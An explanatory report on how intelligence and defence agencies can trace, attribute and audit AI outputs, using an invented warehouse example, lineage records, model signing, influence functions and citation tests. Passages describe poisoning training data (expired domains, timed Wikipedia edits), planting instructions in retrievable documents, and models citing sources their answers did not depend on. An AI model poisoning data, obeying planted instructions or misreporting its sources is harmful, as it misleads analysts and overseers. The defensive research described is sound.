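# Explainability, provenance and audit trails for AI outputs in intelligence and defence

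## The questions an official must answer about a model's output

Intelligence agencies and armed forces use AI models to translate and summarise reports, find objects in satellite pictures and, increasingly, draft assessments. Officials may later have to account to a commander, an inspector or a committee of legislators for what they did with the results. Explainability covers methods that try to show why a model produced a given output. Provenance is the documented origin and history of a piece of data, a model or an output. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a system and its users did. Each addresses a different part of the question "why did it say that?"

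Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in writing it. Ellis expects all of the agency's analytic platforms to have AI "co-workers" within two years. They will help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps for the US government, already stamps its AI-made products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), its then director told a conference covered by Breaking Defense. The stamp shows readers that software made the product, but not why the software produced that result.

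### The warehouse: an invented example

In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks a language model whether a warehouse at a foreign port still stores missiles. The system retrieves six reports from a classified archive, and the model outputs "likely" with a paragraph of support. The analyst puts the answer into an assessment, a supervisor approves it, and a commander reads it. Two months later, an inspector asks why the system produced that answer.

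A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every word, or part of a word, that could come next. It adds one of them to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The weights are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. During training, software processes a vast amount of text and adjusts the weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. Later rounds train the model to give useful answers. The weights contain no entry for the warehouse that anyone could look up.

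The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. It includes the analyst's question and usually some standing instructions from the developers, which the analyst may never have seen. Here it also includes the six reports, because the agency uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. The model does not receive the rest of the archive. It can still draw on information retained in its weights from training, perhaps an old news story about the port, and the wording of the answer may not show which source it used.

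Most systems choose each next word by a weighted random draw, called sampling, so the same prompt can produce "likely" on one run and "unclear" on the next. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, describes a case where ten answers to one medical question fall into groups of seven, two and one by meaning. The entropy of that split, a standard measure of spread, is about 0.80, or 73% of the maximum for three groups, which the review treats as a warning sign. If the analyst had asked about the warehouse ten times, the answers might have split in the same way, but the assessment includes only one of them. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, since a model given six misleading reports can be wrong on every run.

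An image classifier's output is easier to question than a language model's. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the Maven programme, which uses computer vision models to detect and identify objects in imagery and video. People label a large number of pictures, and training adjusts the weights until the model's labels match theirs. Given a new picture, a typical model marks a region, attaches a label from a fixed list ("truck", "launcher") and gives a score. The same picture and weights normally yield the same result, and testers can count errors on pictures whose contents they know. Explaining the label means finding which parts of the picture affected the score. The word "likely" is harder to explain because the language model's choice could have been affected by the phrasing of the question, the standing instructions, any of the six reports, the training text or random sampling.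 American analytic standards also tie "likely" to a range of odds, whereas the model produced it as a probable next word.

### Four questions in one

The inspector's "why did it say that?" runs together four questions:

- What ran, and on what inputs?
- What in the inputs, the training or the computation caused the answer?
- Did the evidence justify the answer?
- Who relied on the answer, and with what authority?

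Good records can establish what ran: the version of the model, the instructions, the sampling settings, and the text of the six reports as they stood that day. But suppliers change weights and standing instructions after release, and users change the archive, so an inspector who opens the system two months later may be looking at a different one, as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out. Records of the run also differ from records of the training. *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflow* (2026), which proposes a way to test how AI systems rely on their sources, logs the source, passage and time of each retrieved text, and expressly draws no conclusion from these logs about which training data shaped the answer.

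An official may ask why a model produced a particular output. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution estimates which inputs most influenced the output, written rationales justify it in ordinary language, and counterfactual explanations look for a minimal change to the input that would alter it. These explanations can conflict for the same output.

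A second analyst could judge whether the evidence about ports and missiles justified "likely" without knowing anything about the model. The six reports might support the answer even if the model reached it badly, for example by echoing the analyst's leading question. A full record of the model's steps would not prove that the reports support the answer; as Chaturvedi and colleagues write, "a log records production without establishing correctness". This case is relatively easy because it concerns whether something is in a certain place. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2024), an essay in the CIA's journal by a self-described sceptic of generative AI, ranks such questions among the most rudimentary in intelligence. The more important ones concern will and intent, which a photograph cannot confirm afterwards.

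An official must also be able to say who had the authority to delegate work to software. In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret what they cannot firsthand. An analyst who uses software delegates part of that job again. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that engineering records often leave out who approved a change, under what conditions and for what reasons. Even a record that names the approver doesn't establish that the decision was right. Under a design principle from the US standards body NIST, an organisation can trace each security-relevant action to the person or body on whose behalf it took place, but *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) observes that nothing in such a trace determines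 whether the action was justified.

The main tools divide up as follows.

| Tool | What it would hold for the warehouse answer | Question it is meant to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage record | Which data, code and earlier models went into the model, who made it and when | What ran |
| Runtime attestation | Signed evidence, usually from a processor, of the software (and sometimes the model) loaded at the time | What ran |
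| Output audit log | The prompt, the six reports, the settings, the answer and what people then did with it | What ran and on what inputs; who relied on it |
| Source citation | Pointers from sentences in the answer to particular reports | Whether the evidence justified the answer |
| Explanation | An account of which inputs or internal steps drove the answer | What caused the answer |

The last column gives each tool's purpose, which the tool may not achieve. A citation helps the second analyst find the report, but someone still has to read and judge it. An explanation can be fluent but wrong about the model. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation reflects what produced the output.

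### Why a complete record is not yet a cause

Suppose the log of the warehouse query is complete. It records the exact prompt, the weights, the settings, the random numbers behind each draw and every word in order. An engineer can replay the query on the same model with the same inputs and get the same "likely". The inspector now knows every step of the run, but still doesn't know which change would have altered the answer, because that depends on runs that never took place. To find out, someone has to run the query again with one thing changed, such as leaving out the fourth report, using a neutral wording or taking a different draw, and keep everything else the same.

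Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, build their method around this gap. It is designed for accidents caused by the joint actions of fleets of robots and AI agents. The method keeps a tamper-evident record of their messages, in which a later alteration shows, and then tests causes by replaying the incident without a suspect message to see whether the harm still occurs. The replay is needed because reading a log is a poor way to find a cause. On an earlier benchmark that they cite, AI judges were given the log of a failed run, and the best methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but they would still have to guess the cause from a single run.

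Removing one thing at a time can mislead too. Say that two of the six reports, from different informants, each describe missile crates going into the warehouse, and that either would have been enough for "likely". Delete one and the answer stands. Delete the other instead and it stands again, so a naive test clears both reports, although the answer changes once both are gone. Du and Chen handle this with a degree of responsibility. They look for the smallest set of items *X* whose change would have averted the outcome, if need be while holding another set *W* at its actual values, and give each member of *X* the grade

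1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

where the bars mean "number of items in". The two reports get one half each, and three interchangeable reports would get a third each. The grades aren't shares of blame and needn't add up to one.

Du and Chen's scheme covers two more cases in which the warehouse log would mislead a reader. First, the search might have fetched a report that the software then cut because the prompt was full. The log lists that report among the documents retrieved, although it never reached the model. The method discards such reports before it tests anything. Second, the search might have missed a recent report of lorries taking the crates away, and the log would not record the omission. The method can count the omission as a cause only if somebody had registered a duty beforehand, perhaps a rule that every search must include the past month's reporting.

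All this depends on being able to run the query again. Exact replay needs fixed weights, software that behaves identically each time and an otherwise idle server, because handling several requests at once changes the order in which the machine adds numbers, which changes the rounding. With a closed model on the supplier's own servers, the inspector has to run the query many times and compare how often each answer appears. The inspector might find that "likely" appeared in 70% of runs with the fourth report and 20% without it, with some margin of error. That would be a good answer for most purposes, but it would not show what determined the result of the one run the commander relied on.

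It also stops at the model's inputs. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) notes that two runs can reach the same answer, with similarly plausible explanations, through different internal computations. A plausible explanation therefore does not establish where the answer came from. Full access to a model's internals isn't enough on its own either, because the signals found there are only diagnostic until an experiment isolates their effect, according to *Finding Icebergs in Language-Model Workflow*.

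The word "traceability" tends to obscure the difference because it is used for both. NIST's principle requires only that actions can be traced to someone. *Outlining Traceability* (2021), a study of how AI policies around the world use the term, calls for records of how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, combined so that they explain why it behaves as it does. An agency buying "full traceability" should find out which kind the product provides.

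### What is different about intelligence and defence

Hospitals and banks face the same four questions, but people outside them can demand answers. Among the examples in Chaturvedi and colleagues, a patient can contest a decision through the hospital's own review procedures, and a refused borrower in the United States is owed specific reasons. The people who work near the warehouse have no such route and will probably never learn that the assessment exists. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks describes opaque AI inside an already secret decision process, where courts largely defer to the executive and congressional overseers lack staff and expertise. Legal and policy duties do apply, but in practice only insiders with clearances are likely to read the warehouse log, and nobody affected by a mistake can write in to correct it.

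Secrecy also restricts what insiders can see. The commander may lack clearance for the report that a citation points to. A log that copies all six reports is as sensitive as the most sensitive of them, so fewer people are allowed to open it.

Rival intelligence services conceal, distort and poison what an agency collects. Brown compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and slipping in others from a different puzzle. This undercuts provenance in a way that few civilian users have to worry about. A planted report can have a real informant, a real date and an unbroken chain of custody, and still be false. Tracing the answer back to that report would show the inspector where "likely" came from, but not that the report was a lie. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) surveys this sort of link. An adversary can also attack the model directly, by corrupting its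 training data or by hiding instructions in a document that the system is likely to retrieve.

Time is also short. Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that one targeting cell using Maven cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes in an exercise. Army leaders want units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If twenty people worked in parallel (the size of another Maven team Whitworth praised), each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is too little time to read six reports. At that pace, most of the checking has to happen before the system goes into use or after the decision.

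Some of the information an inspector needs may belong to a company. Just Security's *Harnessing the Transformative Potential of AI in Intelligence Analysis* argues that analysts have to know a model's training data, biases and ways of failing before they rely on it, while suppliers want to keep that information private. Ellis has said that one supplier's "whims" must not limit what the CIA does with AI, and Defense One reports that the agency wants to spread its work across several vendors. That would protect the agency against losing any one of them, but it would also have more closed models to keep track of. The agency can log its own prompts and approvals whichever model it uses, but it depends on the model's builder for information about what went into it.

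## Records of where a model and its training data came from

A lineage record documents a model's history from its training data to its release. In the warehouse example, suppose the agency bought a general-purpose language model from a supplier. A contractor then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 40,000 of the agency's old reports so that its answers would read like the agency's own.

The record should begin with the supplier's dataset. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* calls for the source, collection method and licence of each part of it. Software then cleans the dataset by removing duplicates and filtering out unwanted pages. Each pass creates a new version, so the record has to identify the one used for training. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) adds two details, whether the data are real or synthetic and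 how the makers split them between training and testing. The entry for the training run covers the code and settings, in enough detail for someone to repeat the run, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at various points during training.

Fine-tuning starts from one of these checkpoints and uses the 40,000 reports. It may also use people's ratings of the model's answers, which have their own provenance. Evaluation entries record the model version and test version for each score. The release entry records who approved the model and for which uses.

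With these records, staff can look up which training run produced the released weights, or what changed between two versions when performance fell. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026), which designs such a record for hospital software, notes that staff would otherwise have to reconstruct the history from written descriptions and improvised spreadsheets.

### The W3C provenance model

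Several organisations hold parts of this history, so they need a common way to write it down. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the consortium that also sets standards for the web, has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a dataset or a file of weights. An activity, such as a cleaning job, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. A small record for the warehouse model, in the standard's own notation, could look like this:

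```
entity(base-model)
entity(old-reports)
entity(cleaned-reports)
entity(warehouse-model)
activity(cleaning)
activity(fine-tuning)
agent(records-office)
agent(contractor)
agent(agency)

used(cleaning, old-reports)
wasGeneratedBy(cleaned-reports, cleaning)
wasAssociatedWith(cleaning, records-office)

used(fine-tuning, base-model)
used(fine-tuning, cleaned-reports)
wasGeneratedBy(warehouse-model, fine-tuning, 2026-03-02T18:40:00)
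wasAssociatedWith(fine-tuning, contractor)
actedOnBehalfOf(contractor, agency)
```

An engineer can follow these lines backwards from the model to the old reports, or forwards from the reports to everything made from them. If an informant turns out to be a fabricator, the agency can follow the lines forwards to find every model that the informant's reports went into.

The record contains no statement that the model's answers derive from any particular report. PROV has a relation for derivation, but W3C warns that an activity using one thing and then producing another is not enough to establish it. For example, a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas, so the finished picture does not derive from that paint. The standard does not specify how to determine when one thing affected another.

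Somebody also has to write each line of the provenance record. The standard allows for this by treating a set of provenance statements as an entity with an author and a date. The supplier would be the author for everything that happened before the agency bought the base model.

Software can produce much of the record automatically. *yProv4ML* (2025) is a library that writes PROV files during training, though it does not yet record the contribution of each training example. According to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025), most machine-learning tools still store their history in proprietary formats. This makes it hard to join the supplier's part of the record to the contractor's.

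### Datasheets, model cards and bills of materials

Buyers more often receive documents, such as datasheets and model cards. A datasheet records who made a dataset and why, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses they advise against. A model card lists a model's intended uses, test results and known limitations. People often compile both by hand for a particular release.

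An AI bill of materials records where a model and its training data came from in a form that software can read. The idea comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists the parts of a product. Software companies adopted it so that customers could check whether software they ran contained a faulty component. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended one such format, SPDX, to cover datasets and models. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has 20 fields for a model, including its version, training data, test measures and limitations, and 18 for a dataset, including its origin, collection process and known biases. The main alternative is CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP.

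Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory. The group started with 103 candidate fields and required only a few that real projects were likely to have, hoping that more companies would adopt the format. A supplier can therefore comply while leaving most fields blank.

SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024), which introduces a white paper based on industry experts' experience, reports that adoption has been slow and that many of these documents are incomplete or inaccurate. It attributes this to the complexity of AI systems and to gaps in developers' knowledge of them. Some researchers have used language models to fill in missing history, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) warns that a model may invent the missing entries.

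### What a signature proves

Nobody can tell by looking at a file of weights whether someone has tampered with it. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights" and gives this as the reason to sign them. The OpenSSF Model Signing format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out, works as follows:

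1. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the release. This is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key, which only the publisher should hold.
3. The buyer's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

If both checks succeed, the files are the ones the key's holder signed. NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way. The buyer still has to know who holds the key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that buyers using this signing service enter the identity they expect and the login provider that verifies it. IBM, for instance, has users confirm that a particular company account signed the model. An intruder who took over that account could produce a valid signature.

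The signature does not record how the model was made. Maruseac and colleagues list training-data sources among the details they hope to add later. Even then, a signed statement about the data would prove only who made the statement.

| Item in the record | What a check can establish | Who the buyer must trust for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a dataset | The file matches the one the curator listed | The curator, for what is in it |
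| Cleaning step in a PROV record | The input and output files match their hashes, if the record includes them | Whoever ran the job, for what it removed |
| Training-data field in a model card or bill of materials | Who made the statement, if they signed it | The supplier, for its truth and completeness |
| Evaluation score | Whether the result repeats, if the buyer has the model and the test | The supplier, for the choice of test and for keeping test questions out of training |
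| Signature on the model's files | The files are unchanged since signing | The key's holder, and the certificate authority or login provider behind the key |

### When the record and the system part company

A model card describes one release, so it doesn't cover the later changes that Chaturvedi and colleagues warn about. Suppose the supplier's card for the warehouse model dates from March. In May the supplier adjusts the weights, and in June the agency rewrites the standing instructions and adds a new archive for the system to search. Any of these could change the model's output from "likely" to "unclear", but the card would still accurately describe the model as it was in March. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* therefore recommends giving version numbers to instructions, search indexes and safety settings as well as to weights.

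If the agency holds the files, it can compare their hashes with the signed list to check whether the weights have changed. It can't do this when the model runs on the supplier's servers. The agency would then need evidence from the machine itself about what was running.

Provenance is harder to record when a supplier keeps its training data private, because the PROV record above then begins at `base-model`. An agency can try to obtain more information through its contract. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes how cryptographers are also working on ways for a supplier to prove properties of its data, such as its overall statistical make-up, without handing the data over. Such a proof could show that a certain share of the text was Arabic, for example, but not that the text was true.

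### Poisoned data with a clean record

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on securing AI data. The guidance advises organisations to record provenance in a signed, append-only database (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). New entries never overwrite old ones, so no single person can rewrite the history unnoticed. Anyone who revises a dataset should sign the revision. Staff should check the database's certificate whenever they use it for a training run, and should abort the run and audit the data if the check fails.

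The agencies add that buyers should strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate gives limited assurance, because a supplier that has barely looked for compromised data can honestly say it knows of none. In the same guidance, they call filtering bad material out of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor".

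It also describes two cheap ways to poison a public dataset, which researchers worked out in 2023. In one, the attacker targets an image collection that is distributed as a list of web addresses. Some of the domains on the list expire, and the attacker can buy them and replace the pictures. For many datasets, about $1,000 buys enough control for an effective attack, and in one case $60 was enough. Curators can defend against this by publishing a hash of each original picture, so that anyone who downloads a substitute can see that it doesn't match.

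Checking hashes does not detect the other attack. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, and an attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, leaving volunteers no time to undo the changes first. By the guidance's estimate, this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. The official copy then contains the false text, so the hash will match for everyone who downloads it.

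The same trick could work on an intelligence archive. A rival service might have run a double agent for ten years and fabricated 300 of the 40,000 old reports. The records office would clean the reports, sign the result and pass it to the contractor, and every check would succeed. For unvetted web data, the agencies advise relying on claims that appear in many separate places, which forces an attacker to corrupt many sources. A state service may well be able to do that. If the deception is discovered, the lineage record will at least show which models to withdraw, including any later built on the warehouse model.

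### From the training set to one answer

Withdrawing the model would be an overreaction if the 300 false reports had no effect on answers like "likely". The lineage record can't show whether they did, because training used every report to adjust the same set of weights and the record doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

The direct test is to leave out one example, train the model again and compare the answers. With millions of examples that means millions of training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and researchers later adapted to neural networks, estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

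I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

The symbols have these meanings:

- z is a training example, such as one old report.
- z′ is the text to explain, here the warehouse answer together with its prompt.
- θ\* is the set of weights at the end of training.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a text a low probability.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list showing how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The raised T means that the lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and added up, once H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them.
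- H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradient itself changes as the weights change, averaged over all n training examples. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

A positive score means that leaving out training example z would make the answer less probable. Dividing the score by n, the number of training examples, estimates how much the loss would rise. In a toy model with a single weight, gradients of 3 and 2 and a curvature of 4 give a score of 3 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1.5. With 1,000 training examples, leaving out z would raise the loss by about 0.0015.

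The estimate takes the effect of a tiny reduction in the weight given to z and extends it in a straight line. It assumes that training stopped exactly where the loss was lowest and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from that point. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. A common repair, damping, adds a small constant to H so that it can be inverted. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such repairs move the score away from the effect of leaving out z. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so practical methods replace it with something much smaller.

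Even with an exact calculation, leaving out one example can miss the influence of a claim that many documents repeat. If fifty documents contain the same claim, removing any one changes little, just as deleting one of the two reports about missile crates left "likely" in place.

### How well attribution works in tests

Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether high influence scores fall on the right training examples. They picked out every sentence in a body of text that had a particular feature, such as a grammatical construction or the two names in a fact. They trained one model on the full text and another on the text without those sentences. Where only the full model gave the right answer, they looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. For one construction ("there are few cars"), up to 86% of these were sentences they had picked out. For facts, such as Warsaw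 being the capital of Poland, the highest share was 35%.

For a model trained on Wikipedia, two-thirds of the sentences that one leading method ranked highest for a fact contained only one of the fact's two names. These may not all be mistakes, since models also learn from indirect evidence. Removing the sentences that supported each fact lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, partly because the removals happened to correct some wrong answers. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

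In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each one from. When only one document contained a fact, the attribution method TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When fifty documents contained it, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Irrelevant documents that imitated the question's wording reduced its score to nearly zero. The fifty-document result is discouraging for intelligence archives, where important claims tend to appear in many reports.

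Yu and colleagues found that the loss function caused much of the problem. If the model gives the correct next word a probability p, the standard gradient for that word includes a factor of 1 − p. A word that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore keeps only a hundredth of its weight, even if it contains the fact. They removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The change to the loss also helped on an existing benchmark that checks results by retraining the model. These gains suggest that some earlier failures came from poor design choices and could be fixed.

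The task closest to finding the 300 false reports is finding a few bad examples in a large set. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, hid 20 harmful examples in fine-tuning data for a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model. Influence methods identified them with at least 92% accuracy when they made up half the data, but with at most 7.3% accuracy when they made up 8%. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal state on the answer with its state on each training example, scored about 98%. But the same method did badly throughout Yu and colleagues' tests, so its success may depend on how distinctive the bad examples are.

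Methods also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve of them on seven fine-tuned models. Agreement was moderate among methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, and low between methods that use different kinds. An inspector who ran two methods on the warehouse answer could easily get two different lists of reports. The order of training matters too, so *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia edits affect models' values, repeated its analysis with five different orders.

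Model size alone no longer rules these methods out. *LoRIF* (2026) applies one to a model with 70 billion weights. An AI judge gave the top-ranked training examples an average relevance score of 2.9 out of 5. That may be good enough to suggest where an investigator should look, but it is weak support for a finding.

### Matching text and causing an answer

*OLMoTrace* instead searches a model's training data for wording that also appears in its output. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models, whose makers publish all of their training data, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Its index lists every starting point in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so the system can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

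For each position in an answer, the software finds the longest run of words that also appears in the training data. It drops runs that lie inside longer ones, then keeps the remaining runs with the rarest combinations of words, about 23 in an answer of average length. It then fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by how many important words they share with the question and answer. The process takes about four and a half seconds.

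Suppose the warehouse answer came from an OLMo model and contained the phrase "crates consistent with short-range missiles", and OLMoTrace found those words in an old news story. The inspector would know that the phrase was in the training data, but the model might still have put it together from other pages or copied it from one of the six reports in the prompt. A document making the same claim in Russian could have had a large effect on the answer and would not appear in the results. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar weakness with code. Renaming the variables broke up the runs of matching text, and for longer passages the true source no longer ranked first.

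Liu and colleagues say users should not read the matches as causes of an answer or as evidence for it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a feature that retrieves training examples the model represents in a similar way to its output. The paper calls this similarity and does not claim that the examples influenced the output.

To claim that training examples influenced an output, one has to change the training data and see what happens to the output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) did this for four passages of generated text, retraining from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 examples that its method had ranked highest. The agency could test its own fine-tuning in the same way, by repeating it without the 300 false reports and asking about the warehouse again several times. It could not do this for the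 base model unless the supplier provided the data and someone paid for the training.

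## Tracing an answer to the documents behind it

The agency holds all six reports in the warehouse prompt, so it can test their effect on the answer much more easily than the effect of the training data. US intelligence agencies have rules for how analysts cite such reports, which can also be used to judge an AI system's citations.

### What human analysts have to show

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issues these rules as numbered directives. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe how credible their sources are, including whether the information is still current and whether someone may be practising deception. They must separate what the sources reported from their own assumptions and judgements. They also express likelihood on a fixed scale, on which "likely" means a 55–80% chance.

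An analyst's confidence in a judgement depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it, and is separate from the likelihood of the event. An analyst might think a warehouse probably stores missiles but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one informant. To avoid confusion, ODNI's directive forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in one sentence. Agencies have still applied confidence levels inconsistently, which the National Intelligence University blames on the directive's lack of a definition.

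Under ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or "a specific aspect of analysis" depends on one. Further reading goes in a separate, optional list. An endnote is therefore partly a causal claim by the analyst that the judgement depends on the cited report. It should point to the most original source that has the information in usable form. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, covering their weaknesses, which ones matter most and where they conflict. If a source may change or disappear, such as a web post, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

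In December 2024 ODNI revised Standard 206-01, which applies these rules to public and commercial information, and added requirements for citing AI. According to Pangea Research, analysts must describe an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should also identify who created or owns the data, where they are stored and what the provider changed.

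Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post from a software vendor, reproduces the standard's sample description of a generative AI source. The description names an invented platform, TalkXYZ, and quotes the prompt, a request for a report on Beijing with "citations from National Geographic". A reader could repeat that prompt but couldn't tell from the description which articles, if any, the platform retrieved.

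A trainer of open-source analysts told Federal News Network that the standard applies across the agencies and to all-source analysis. But it deals with public and commercial information, so it isn't obvious how an analyst should cite a model that has summarised six classified reports. The Belfer Center (2024) has argued for updating Directive 203 to make clear who owns an analysis that AI helped to produce. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included both directives and the standard, with a notice that all such policies were under review.

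### How a system attaches citations

A retrieval system first cuts its archive into passages and indexes them. A study in The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's research journal, used a public test collection of nearly 11 million web pages. The organisers had split the pages into 113.5 million ten-sentence passages, each sharing five sentences with the next.

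When an analyst asks a question, the system ranks the passages. The study compared three ways of doing this:

- BM25 scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains, with more weight for rare words.
- Dense retrieval converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the closest passages.
- SPLADE adds related words to the question and the passages, then matches words.

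BM25 could miss a report that calls the missiles "the long items". The other two methods have a better chance of finding it.

The system then puts the top passages into the prompt, usually numbered, and the model writes the answer. The NSA's researchers and their partners had GPT-4o answer 120 questions using the 20 best passages that each method found. Two AI judges compared the answers in pairs. The judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Each judge preferred the dense-retrieval answer to the BM25 answer on 56 questions. One judge preferred the BM25 answer on 22 questions and the other on 25, and the rest were ties. Shuffling the 20 BM25 passages made little difference. Choosing the right passages therefore mattered more than ordering them, at least for the answer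 quality that the judges compared.

The same researchers built a prototype that lets analysts question a large set of documents. It could find the departure time of a flight to Denver because one document contained the answer. It had more trouble with requests such as listing every product in the collection, where retrieval might miss some relevant documents and the rest might not fit in the prompt. If the documents are processed in batches, and the report linking Person A to Person B is in a different batch from the one linking Person B to Person C, the model may never connect A to C.

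The model can write its citations along with the answer, or the system can add them afterwards by searching for a passage that matches each finished sentence. Citations added afterwards can't record what the model drew on, because the answer already exists when the search begins. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets and found a consistent trade-off between how many claims receive a citation and how many of the citations are correct. Retrieval quality had the largest effect for both approaches.

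### Support and faithfulness

A citation has support if the cited document backs the claim, but this doesn't establish that the model used the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) faithful if the document was retrieved, backs the statement and had a causal effect on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same problem in legal work, where a model's verdict may name a real and accurate authority that the verdict does not depend on.

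Suppose the warehouse answer makes five claims, each with a citation to one report. For each claim, the inspector checks whether the cited report supports it, then removes that report and runs the query again.

| Claim | Does the cited report back it? | After removing that report | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates went in on 3 March | Yes | The claim disappears | Only this report mentions it |
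| The guard doubled in April | Yes | The claim disappears | Only this report mentions it |
| The warehouse dates from 1998 | Yes | The claim stays | The model learned the date in training |
| A state shipping firm owns it | Yes | The claim stays | A second report also names the firm |
| No lorries have left since March | No | Not tested | The cited report covers only February |

Four of the five citations (80%) have support, but removing the cited report changes the answer for only two of those four. The citation for the shipping firm may still be faithful, since the model could have drawn on both reports. The inspector can remove all six reports at once to distinguish that case from the construction date. The owner's name should then disappear from the answer, while "1998" will probably remain.

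The inspector could also change "1998" to "2021" throughout the reports and ask again. If the model still answers 1998, the date came from its weights. An agency could use this test on a supplier's closed model, because it only requires editing the documents and rerunning the query.

### What experiments have found

Wallat and colleagues made an early attempt to measure faithfulness with Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents. They used 1,444 real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. After the model had cited a document for a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin", the researchers added the phrase to the end of a different document and ran the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if that document was random, and 57% of the time if the model had rated it relevant but hadn't cited it before.

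The paper's abstract presents this as "up to 57% of the citations" lacking faithfulness, but the 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited in one version of the test. An agency therefore can't use it to estimate how many of its ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test does show that a few matching words can be enough for the model to cite a document.

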